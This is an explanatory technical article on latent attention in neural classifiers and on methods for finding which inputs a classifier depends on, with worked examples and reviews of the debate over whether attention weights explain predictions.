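# Latent attention: how to detect which inputs a classifier without attention layers depends on

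## Built-in attention, latent attention and what it means to depend on an input

Latent attention is a trained neural network's uneven reliance on different parts of its input when none of its layers compute attention weights. Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017) used the term in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*; other researchers call it "implicit attention". It matters because a network can produce correct answers from parts of the input that its users would consider irrelevant. For example, a network may label a photograph "ship" mostly because of the hull or mostly because of the water around it. It can be equally accurate either way on photographs taken at sea, but if it relies on the water, it may mislabel a ship in dry dock. Detecting this problem beforehand requires working out which pixels the label depends on, and a network without attention layers has no ready-made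 weights over pixels to inspect.

### Two classifiers without attention layers

A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a document, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by arithmetic. The input enters as an array of numbers (for a grayscale photograph, the brightness of each pixel) and passes through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and puts every sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. The last layer produces one number per class, which is that class's score, or logit. A function with the name softmax then converts the scores s₁, …, sₘ into probabilities:

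pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ))

Training adjusts the weights inside the layers until the probabilities fit a large set of labelled examples. After that the weights stay fixed, and every new input goes through the same arithmetic.

Among networks without attention, the convolutional network is the standard design for images. Grimm and colleagues built a small one to recognise handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels with one shrunken digit somewhere in it. The first layer has ten filters, each a grid of 4 by 4 weights. The network places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the sixteen products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. A second layer applies twenty filters to the results in the same way, and a final layer combines its output into ten scores, one for each digit.

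For text, the same researchers used a bag-of-words classifier, which sorts newsgroup posts into twenty topics. Its input is a list of how many times each word in the vocabulary occurs in the post. The list does not record word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical scores. The network multiplies the counts by an embedding matrix, a table that holds a vector of 50 numbers for each word, and divides by the length of the post to get the average word vector. Two hidden layers of 200 and 150 units and a softmax turn that average into topic probabilities.

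The averaging step gives every occurrence of every word the same weight, which is 1/40 in a post of forty words. But "floppy" and "use" are unlikely to have the same influence on whether a post is classified as computer hardware, because they have different vectors and the later layers may amplify one direction and shrink another. The network contains no single number that measures each word's influence.

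### What an attention layer computes

An explicit attention layer does compute such numbers. It works out weights over parts of the input, or over internal representations of those parts, and combines them by those weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the best-known version, which forms the core of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Every input part i has two vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. A further vector, the query q, represents whatever the network is computing at that moment. The layer takes three steps:

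1. It compares the query with each key: eᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d, where d is the length of the key vectors.
2. It turns the results into weights: αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).
3. It adds up the values by those weights: z = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ.

The weights are never negative and sum to one. Dividing by √d keeps the comparison scores from growing with the vectors' length d. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on a single part and make training difficult.

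Suppose three words have compatibilities e of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1, the layer's output is 0.67 − 0.09 = 0.58.

Researchers first added attention layers to neural networks to improve performance. Earlier translation networks compressed each source sentence into a vector of fixed length. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was a bottleneck, so they let the network compute a new weighted sum over the source words for each word of the translation. On an English–French test, their network scored 26.75 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a network without the attention layer. When plotted, the weights also showed a plausible alignment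 between French and English words. Classifiers can use the same kind of weighted sum, and *Self-Attention* (2018) applies it to judging the sentiment of texts.

A convolution is also a weighted sum, but its weights do not depend on the input. In *Attention and Memory in Deep Learning*, a lecture in a series by DeepMind and University College London, Alex Graves described attention as weights that depend on the data. A convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image and at every position in it. It also covers only a few neighbouring positions at a time. Fleuret's course slides, *Attention Mechanisms*, list a small network of five convolutional layers with filters five positions wide, in which each output number can depend on at most 21 neighbouring inputs. An attention layer connects all positions in one step. The softmax at the end of a classifier also produces numbers that sum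 to one, but they are assigned to classes rather than parts of the input, so it does not make the classifier an attention network.

Despite its name, "multi-head latent attention" is an explicit attention layer. It compresses keys and values into a short "latent" vector to save memory, and is used in language models such as DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

### Two accounts of attention without an attention layer

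Graves told his audience that deep networks naturally learn "a form of implicit attention", meaning that they respond more strongly to some parts of the data than to others. He held that this is true of neural networks in general. One of his examples is a translation network that Kalchbrenner and colleagues published in 2016, which has no attention layer. He said implicit attention allows it to put the German "zu erreichen" in a different place from the English "to reach". The network's Jacobian, a table of how sensitive each output is to each input, shows these differences in response "to a first approximation". For the digit classifier above, that table has ten rows and 784 columns.

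He still saw reasons to add an explicit attention mechanism. It can save computation, handle images of any size by taking in a fixed-size window at a time, and process a still image sequentially. He said it is also easier to interpret.

Grimm and colleagues argued that attention layers act as filters on the input. If the weight on some part is close to zero, that part adds almost nothing to the weighted sum, so replacing it with reasonable noise would barely change the output. They named this property "selective replaceability". Checking for it requires only feeding altered inputs to a network and comparing the outputs, so the check also works on networks without attention layers, such as a convolutional network or a bag-of-words classifier. If noise disturbs the output when placed in some parts of the input but not in others, the network has latent attention to the parts where noise disturbs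 it. Grimm and colleagues then trained a second network, a Latent Attention Network, to find those parts.

The premise about filters holds most literally for what Graves called hard attention, where the network receives only a few small windows of an image and the pixels outside them never enter the computation. It holds less literally for the soft weights of the formula above, because replacing a word changes its key as well as its value, and the new key can change all the weights. In the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues, the vector at each position also carries information about the entire sentence, so a low weight on a position does not cut off the word there. The check is still valid without the analogy that suggested it, because it directly tests whether the network's output changes when noise replaces part of the input.

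### Three questions about dependence

Graves and Grimm and colleagues describe the same phenomenon with similar words, but the procedures they propose can give opposite results on the same network. The Jacobian measures the response to tiny changes. Replacement by noise is a large change. To say that an output depends on an input part is to say that the output would change if the part changed in some stated way, and at least three questions hide behind the phrase:

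- **Small change:** does the output move if this part changes slightly?
- **Replacement:** does the output move if something else takes this part's place?
- **Sufficiency:** is this part enough on its own, that is, does the output stay the same if everything else gives way to something else?

The small-change test and the replacement test can give different results for the same input. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) describes a network that doubles its input and then caps the result at 1. (The paper prints "max" in the formula, but the cap it describes requires "min".) For an input of 1, the doubled value is 2 and the output is 1. Changing the input to 0.99 leaves the output at 1, because 1.98 is still above the cap, so the input is irrelevant by the small-change test. Replacing the input with 0 lowers the output to 0, so the output depends entirely on the input by the replacement test.

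The outputs of large image classifiers level off in much the same way. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, scaled the pixels of each gradually from black to full brightness, and recorded the output for the top class of Inception, a convolutional network. For most of the photographs, the output had levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness. Dimming such a photograph slightly would therefore reveal very little about which parts of it the classifier depends on.

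The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Replacing an already black pixel with black does nothing, though brightening it slightly might shift the score considerably. The replacement test therefore needs a stated reference input, meaning whatever stands in for the missing part. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advised choosing it according to what one wants to measure differences against. They used all-black images for handwritten digits, because the background is black. For DNA sequences, which have no such background, they used the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the original sequence.

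### The three-word classifier

Replacement and sufficiency come apart in an example small enough to check by hand. Take a classifier of film reviews whose score for "positive" depends on three words only:

s = 3(a + b − ab) − 2c

Here a is 1 if the review contains "excellent" and 0 if it does not; b does the same for "superb" and c for "dull". A score above zero means a positive label. The expression a + b − ab equals 1 when at least one praise word is present, so the first praise word adds 3 points and a second adds nothing. When a and b are each 0 or 1, the expression equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), which a single hidden unit can compute without an attention layer. Shrikumar and colleagues drew a tiny network with the same redundancy. When both of its inputs are on, setting either one to zero does not change the output.

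Removing a word means setting its entry to zero. The formula then gives a score for every possible selection of words:

| Words present | s |
|---|---|
| excellent, superb, dull | 1 |
| excellent, superb | 3 |
| excellent, dull | 1 |
| superb, dull | 1 |
| excellent | 3 |
| superb | 3 |
| dull | −2 |
| none | 0 |

The review with all three words has a score of s = 1. Removing either "excellent" or "superb" alone doesn't change the score, so an investigator who removed words one at a time would report that the classifier uses neither. But removing both lowers the score by 3, to −2, and the label turns negative. The replacement question therefore has a different answer for the pair than for either praise word alone.

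Sufficiency gives a third answer. The smallest sets of words that keep s at 1 are "dull" with "excellent" and "dull" with "superb". Both include "dull", even though it counts against the positive label, because the score would rise to 3 without it. If only the label has to stay positive, a single praise word is enough. A sufficiency test therefore has to specify whether to preserve the score or just the label.

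The same choice arises with real images. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) define a sufficient set as a smallest set of pixels that keeps the predicted class when a masking value replaces all the others. A necessary set is a smallest set that changes the class when it is masked and the rest of the image is left alone. In one example, ResNet50, a convolutional network, labels a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels is enough to keep the label, but the confidence falls to 0.04. Restoring it to exactly 0.6 took 82 percent of the image. Either set could reasonably count as the pixels that explain the label.

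In their ladybug photograph, a small group of pixels is enough for ResNet50 to output "ladybug", and so is the whole image. But adding more of the original pixels to the small group (ten according to the figure's caption, twenty according to the text) changes the output to "newt". A sufficient set is therefore sufficient only against a particular background, and restoring more of the original image can change the output. This cannot happen with the three-word classifier, because once a praise word has determined the label, no added word can change it.

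Another drawback of smallest sets is that they can leave out relevant parts of the input. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructed inputs with two image patches, either of which was enough to produce exactly the same output. A method that searches for the smallest region that preserves the output keeps one patch and drops the other. The patch it keeps is sufficient, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the dropped patch is irrelevant.

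Necessity and sufficiency can also be measured over many inputs at once. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) discusses probabilistic versions, in which sufficiency is how often the outcome occurs when the feature is present, and necessity is how often the feature is present when the outcome occurs. If all eight rows of the table are equally likely, every review with "excellent" has a positive label, so its sufficiency is 1. Six of the eight rows are positive and four of those contain "excellent", so its necessity is two thirds. Because these figures describe the classifier over a population of reviews, they don't change the result for the full review, where removing "excellent" has no effect.

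These differences persist in current methods. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) still divides the field into methods that measure how sensitive the output is to a feature and methods that measure how predictive the feature is. Most of these methods produce an attribution map, which assigns one number to each pixel, region or word. One number per word cannot show that either "excellent" or "superb" would be enough without the other. Which words matter in the three-word review depends on how the input is altered and which output the alteration should change or preserve, so two maps that disagree about the review may both be correct if they measure different kinds of dependence.

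## Whether built-in attention weights show what a classifier depends on

The weights in an explicit attention layer may not show which inputs a classifier depends on. The layer computes a weight for every word or image region it reads, and researchers have often displayed these weights as heatmaps over a text and taken the words with the highest weights as the reason for the label. The layer's arithmetic gives reasons to doubt this interpretation, and experiments on text classifiers since 2019 support much of the doubt. Networks with attention layers may therefore need further tests, as networks without them do.

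### What lies between a weight and a word

An attention layer multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, so how much a vector contributes depends on its length as well as its weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

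Transformers provide extreme cases. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes "sinks", which are tokens (words, word pieces or image patches) that receive very high attention although they carry little meaning. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured sinks in models that process both images and text. In most of the model families with sinks, sink patches took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the output vector. Subtracting their contribution barely changed the output's direction. A heatmap of the weights would have marked these patches as the most important. Gemma-4 is an exception, because its sinks have value vectors of ordinary size.

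A part that adds nothing to the sum can still affect the output, because the weights must sum to one and a high weight on that part lowers all the others. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 1. If the first part, whose value is zero, is removed, the second gets the full weight and the output rises to 10. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that sinks in the language model Llama-8B suppress information. Their value vectors are short but point away from those of meaningful words, and setting the first token's value to zero made the outputs of some attention heads shift towards the meaningful words.

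Another problem is that many text classifiers run the words through a recurrent encoder before the attention layer. An encoder such as a bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions, so its internal state at each word also carries information about other words, as in the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues. In a review with the phrase "not dull", a heatmap shows the weight of the state at "dull" on that word alone, although the state can also reflect "not".

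### Changing the weights in a trained classifier

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance. They trained LSTM classifiers with one attention layer on tasks such as judging film reviews and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient (how much the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input entry, with attention held fixed) and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

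On IMDB film reviews, attention's agreement with gradients averaged 0.37, and its agreement with leaving words out was about 0.3. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, agreement with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the recurrent encoder had caused the low agreement by mixing the words. The contrast also makes it less likely that the low agreement was merely due to irrelevant words adding noise to the rankings, because such noise should have lowered agreement for both encoders.

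When two rankings agree poorly, either or both could be wrong. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as the truth, but they found that gradients and leaving words out usually agreed better with each other than with attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods in general tend to disagree.

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but not the encoder's states. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. For many texts, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The main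 exception was the diabetes task. When the classifier detected the disease, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words gave clear evidence.

Such substitutes are easy to find. Suppose an attention layer scores the three-word review by weighting and adding values of 3 for "excellent", 3 for "superb" and −2 for "dull". Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 2.5. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.3 + 2.4 − 0.2, which is also 2.5, but the heatmap now highlights "superb" instead of "excellent".

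### What the adversarial weights prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this freedom to vary the weights is unsurprising, because a two-class model reduces a review to a single number, while an average IMDB review has 179 words over which to distribute the weights. They also objected that Jain and Wallace overwrote a trained network's weights separately for each text. A real network computes its weights with a component trained together with its other layers, so adversarial weights are a serious alternative only if some trained network would produce them.

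They therefore tried to train one. Their adversarial network a learned to imitate the outputs of a base network b while moving its attention weights away from those of b, by minimising

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' class probabilities, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. Such networks do exist. On IMDB, one reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the base network. The two networks' class probabilities differed by 0.014 on average, and their attention weights differed by 0.405 on another distance measure, whose maximum is about 0.69. On most datasets, though, the weights could not be changed as freely as when Jain and Wallace overwrote them separately for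 each text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained classifiers with equal, fixed attention weights. This lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. When a classifier performs about as well without learned weights, shuffling them reveals little about whether attention can explain a prediction.

In a further test, they gave attention weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. Its F1 scores depended on where the weights came from:

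| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the base network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversarial weights, except on the anemia task, where those weights had stayed closer to the base network's. This is good evidence that ordinary training puts attention on words that carry information about the label. It is weaker evidence that the base network depends on those words, because a word can help the simple classifier even if replacing it would not change the base network's output.

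The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that adversarial weights exist and warned against treating attention as the one true explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace accepted that a text may allow several plausible explanations, and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they substituted. They still differ on whether an explanation has to be unique. The existence of a second network with other weights shows that matching outputs are compatible with very different heatmaps, but it does not settle whether the label depends on "excellent".

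### Erasing weights until the label changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, came closer to testing dependence. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Zeroing a weight removes an encoder state rather than a word, so they tested only whether the weights show which states matter to the layers above.

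Erasing the state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a randomly chosen one. But in recurrent classifiers with attention over sentences, for 84 to 90 percent of the texts, neither erasure changed the label. Redundancy probably explains part of this, because a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough for the label "sports", much as either praise word is enough in the three-word classifier.

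To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith erased states one after another, in descending order of importance, until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label with few erasures. Ranking by attention usually took fewer erasures than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each attention weight. For ten of the sixteen classifiers with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking on more than half of the texts.

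The encoder also made a large difference. Classifiers with recurrent encoders often kept their label until a large share of the states had been removed. Those whose encoders mixed only neighbouring words changed it sooner, and those without an encoder changed it much sooner than that. In the classifiers without an encoder, attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Attention weights are therefore a reasonable first guess at what a classifier depends on if it does not mix words before weighting them, but few modern networks are built that way.

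### Attention weights in recent work

Transformers mix their inputs repeatedly. Each layer has several attention heads with their own weights, so there is no single weight per word to print. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two methods that have become standard replacements for the raw weights. Attention rollout averages each layer's table of weights A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the information that bypasses the layer, and multiplies the results:

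(A₁ + I)/2 · (A₂ + I)/2 · … · (A_L + I)/2

Attention rollout averages each token's attention weights with a weight of 1 for the token itself and 0 for every other token. If a token gives itself a weight of 0.8 and another token 0.2, the averages for that layer are 0.9 and 0.1. Rollout tracks how tokens mix across all the layers but still ignores the value vectors. Relevance propagation passes the class score back through every layer, including the attention layers, and preserves its total at each one.

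*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared attention maps with other methods on four medical image datasets, including images of colon polyps and bone fractures. The attention maps generally did better than GradCAM, a gradient-based method, but worse than methods designed for transformers. Chung and colleagues concluded that the usefulness of attention maps depends on the context.

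*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps from medical vision-language models in three ways. It compared their overlap with the marked finding against their overlap with shifted and random boxes, compared them with outlines drawn by radiologists, and covered 256 patches of each image in turn to see whether the highlighted ones affected the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, whereas the classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Only the covering test checks whether the output depends on the highlighted patches, since a heatmap can match a radiologist's outline even if the model's answer depends on something else.

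Attention weights can also stay nearly the same when the behaviour changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model instructed not to produce a certain word. The average attention to that word within the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and the attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Nobody could have predicted from these averages whether the model would succeed, though the averages could hide differences between individual heads.

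Researchers still use attention weights, and two recent papers treat them as one part of an explanation. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) says the 2019 dispute motivated methods that combine attention with gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes the systematic use of attention within established explanation methods as underexplored.

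### Hard attention

Hard attention seems to avoid these problems because it passes on only selected parts of the input. *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) applies it to ImageNet photographs. The network can choose among 361 positions in a 224 by 224 pixel image, and it computes class scores at each position from a 77 by 77 pixel patch. A separate attention network helps select a sequence of positions, and the final prediction is the average of the scores at those positions.

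In the most accurate version, the selected patches went to a larger classifier, NASNet. With six patches per image, it labelled 75.03 percent of the photographs correctly while processing only 29.47 percent of the image area. To check that the patches were relevant, Elsayed and colleagues blacked them out and gave the images to a separate convolutional network. Its accuracy fell further than when they blacked out areas chosen by other methods. This shows that the patches contain information another classifier uses, but doesn't directly test what Saccader depends on.

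Saccader's design guarantees that, once it has chosen the patches, no pixel outside them can affect the class scores. But the attention network reads the entire image before choosing, and Elsayed and colleagues acknowledged that the selection remains difficult to interpret. For example, given a photograph of a dog and a ball, the network might select the dog when the background is grass and the ball when it is carpet. Replacing the grass with carpet could then change the label, even though none of the selected patches contains grass. Gradients of the class scores would not reveal this dependence, because they are zero for all pixels outside the selected patches. To reveal it, a change to the image must be large enough to alter the selection.

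*A Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes* (2021) avoids this by never showing the model the whole image. The model takes in one small glimpse at a time, each covering 6.25 percent of the image, and sees less than 43.75 percent by the sixth step. Pixels it never reads cannot affect its label. This guarantee covers only the unread pixels, because the model may ignore much of what it does read. The model was also less accurate than a convolutional network that saw the complete images.

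### Why attention layers do not replace outside tests

Soft attention offers no comparable guarantee, because a softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. Its weights show the proportions in which one layer mixed its vectors for one input. Together with the values, they give each vector's exact contribution to the sum, but they do not show how the output would change if the input changed.

The three-word review with attention makes the difference visible. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score was 2.5. Suppose someone deletes a word and the layer rescales the remaining weights to sum to one:

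| Word | Weight | Weight × value | Change in score if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.75 |
| superb | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.21 |
| dull | 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.50 |

"Dull" has the lowest weight and the smallest share of the sum, yet deleting it changes the score more than deleting "superb". Deleting a part with weight α and value v from a sum z changes the output by α(z − v)/(1 − α), so the effect also depends on how far v is from the weighted average z. This formula holds only for a single layer with no encoder before it and only the score after it. In a larger network, deleting a word also changes the other words' states, their weights and everything computed from them. The only way to find the total effect is to alter the input, rerun the whole network and compare the outputs, as for a convolutional network or a bag-of-words classifier.

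## Where selection happens inside networks without attention layers

Convolutional networks and simple text classifiers have no attention weights, but their layers still let some parts of the input through and block others. Much of this selection happens in units that switch off and in pooling steps that keep a single value. Researchers turn the values inside these layers into heatmaps, and in a few designs the heatmap divides the class score exactly among positions in the last layer.

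### Units that switch off

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative values into zero. For example, a hidden unit might compute max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂). If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the unit outputs 1, and a small change in either input changes the output. If x₂ rises to 2, the sum drops to −2 and the unit outputs 0. While x₂ stays at 2, x₁ has no effect until it exceeds 3. The second input therefore acts as a gate on the first, even though the weights 2 and −3 never change.

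As long as the same units stay on, a network of such units computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. An image that turns on different units gets different weights. This loosely fits Graves's description of attention as weights that depend on the data, although no layer computes those weights. In the three-word classifier, the hidden unit max(0, 1 − a − b) falls to zero once one praise word is present, so the second praise word adds nothing.

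### Why central pixels weigh more

A unit in a deep convolutional layer can respond only to the pixels in its receptive field, the area of the image that its filters reach through all the layers below. Pixels within that area do not all affect the unit equally. In the five-layer network on Fleuret's slides, each output depends on 21 inputs. The middle input reaches the output by 381 paths through the layers, and the two outermost inputs by one path each. The middle seven inputs account for 72 percent of the paths. If every filter weight is 1 and there are no ReLUs, raising the middle input by 1 raises the output by 381, while raising an outermost input by 1 raises it by 1.

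Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's impact on a unit by the gradient. They showed that the distribution of impact across the receptive field approaches a bell curve as the number of layers n grows. They called the region with a non-negligible gradient the effective receptive field. Its width grows with √n, whereas the full receptive field grows with n, so the effective share shrinks as networks get deeper. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, such as the same weights in every layer, but networks with random weights and ReLUs produced nearly the same shape in their simulations. In a network that labels street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 afterwards.

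These figures describe single units. The bell curve suggests that a unit in the last layer responds mostly to the pixels near its own position, which matters for the heatmaps below. It does not imply that classifiers favour the centre of a photograph, because a classifier combines units centred on many positions, and a pixel at the edge of one unit's field is in the middle of another's. The term "effective receptive field" is ambiguous, because *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for the entire area that could influence a unit.

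### Phrase detectors in text classifiers

Max pooling selects more severely than a ReLU, because it takes a group of values and passes on only the largest. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied its effect in a common design for judging reviews. The network works in three steps:

1. It turns each word into a vector and slides filters over windows of two to four words. Filter j gives window i the score Fᵢⱼ = uᵢ·fⱼ, where uᵢ strings together the vectors of the words in the window.
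2. It keeps each filter's highest score anywhere in the text and turns negative values into zero: pⱼ = max(0, maxᵢ Fᵢⱼ). This is max-over-time pooling.
3. A linear layer and a softmax convert the pooled values into class probabilities.

Each filter sends only its highest score to the final layer, and that score comes from one phrase. Suppose a filter scores four phrases 0.2, 1.7, 0.4 and 1.1. Only the second phrase's score reaches the final layer. Deleting that phrase lowers the pooled value by only 0.6, because the fourth phrase's score replaces it. Deleting the fourth phrase alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the value by 1.3, to 0.4. (In a real text, a deletion would also create new phrases for the filter to score where the remaining words meet.) A heatmap of the pooled phrases would show 1.7 for the second phrase and nothing for the fourth, although the fourth phrase's score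 determines how much the pooled value falls when the second is deleted.

A phrase can also pass merely because every filter must select one. Jacovi and colleagues called such phrases accidental and set a threshold for each filter to separate them from the rest. They identified the class that the filter supports most, then chose the lowest value above which at least 75 percent of the pooled values came from texts that the network had assigned to that class. On short film reviews, setting everything below the thresholds to zero removed about 44 percent of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99 percent of its values. A list of all the pooled phrases therefore includes many that the classifier can do without. However, individual labels can change while accuracy stays the same, so some discarded phrases may have affected how their own reviews were classified.

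The phrases that pass can be hard to interpret. Some filters respond to several unrelated families of phrases. In a classifier of Yelp reviews, one filter that supports the positive class responded both to phrases like "was super intriguing" and to phrases beginning with "go wrong". The second family fits the positive class despite sounding negative, because on Yelp "go wrong" mostly occurs in phrases such as "can't go wrong".

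Other words matter because they keep a phrase from passing. In a classifier of product reviews, one filter gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5, the sum of 2.3, 3.24 and 3.96 for the three words. For "is not useful", the middle word contributed −3.4 and the total fell to 2.86. Another phrase in the review will usually score higher than that. In that case, "not" has changed the pooled value without appearing in any phrase that reached the final layer.

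*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) tested pooling steps that select the second-highest value, the third-highest and so on, instead of the highest. Performance varied with no clear pattern, and the paper concludes that a value's size has no apparent connection to its importance. The experiment compares pooling rules by how well the classifier performs, so it remains true that under ordinary max pooling, only the highest value reaches the final layer.

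### Maps of activation size

A convolutional layer outputs one grid of numbers per filter. These grids are its feature maps, or channels, and the numbers in them are activations. The simplest heatmap adds up the sizes of the activations at each position. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, defined three versions for a layer with C channels A₁, …, A_C:

- the sum of sizes, |A₁| + … + |A_C|
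- the sum of powers, |A₁|ᵖ + … + |A_C|ᵖ, with p greater than 1, which gives more weight to the strongest activations
- the largest power, max(|A₁|ᵖ, …, |A_C|ᵖ), which counts only one channel per position

All three turn one layer's activations for one image into a single grid. In a face-recognition network, the map from a middle layer was brightest around the eyes, nose and lips, while the map from a top layer covered the whole face.

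Zagoruyko and Komodakis explicitly assumed that the size of an activation indicates its importance. This assumption can fail because the formulas include neither the later layers nor a class. If a channel responds strongly to grass and the final layer gives that channel a weight of zero for "cow", the map still marks the grass. The map is also the same whichever class it is used to explain.

In their main experiment, they trained a small "student" network to imitate the maps of a larger "teacher" as well as to predict labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this lowered one student's error from 8.77 to 7.93 percent, compared with 6.31 percent for its teacher. Imitating the teacher's class probabilities instead lowered the student's error further, to 7.41 percent. The maps evidently carry information that helps a network learn, but a student could benefit from them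 even if the teacher's labels did not depend on the maps' brightest areas.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, brought the class into the map. Their method, class activation mapping (CAM), needs a network that ends in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each channel k to its average over all positions, and one linear layer combines those averages into class scores. Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooled value as a sum over positions, which differs from the average only by a constant factor. With fₖ(x, y) for the activation of channel k at position (x, y) and wₖᶜ for that channel's weight in class c, the score is

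S_c = Σₖ wₖᶜ Σₓᵧ fₖ(x, y) = Σₓᵧ Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y)

Changing the order of the sums is the whole method. The inner sum on the right is the map:

M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y)

Class activation mapping (CAM) combines the last layer's activations with one class's weights to compute a score for that class at each position. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

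The numbers in the map add up exactly to the class score if only pooling and one linear layer follow the activations and the linear layer adds no constant. Zhou and colleagues set this constant to zero. If it is not zero, the map adds up to the score minus the constant. This applies to the score before the softmax, because the softmax probabilities also depend on the other classes.

The class activation map also splits the score among positions in the last layer, none of which corresponds to a fixed piece of the photograph. In the paper's version of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, the map had 14 by 14 positions and was enlarged to the size of the image. Setting the activations at one position to zero would lower the score by exactly M_c(x, y). Blacking out the pixels underneath would have a different effect, because neighbouring positions also respond to those pixels and the position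 itself still responds to pixels around the blacked-out area.

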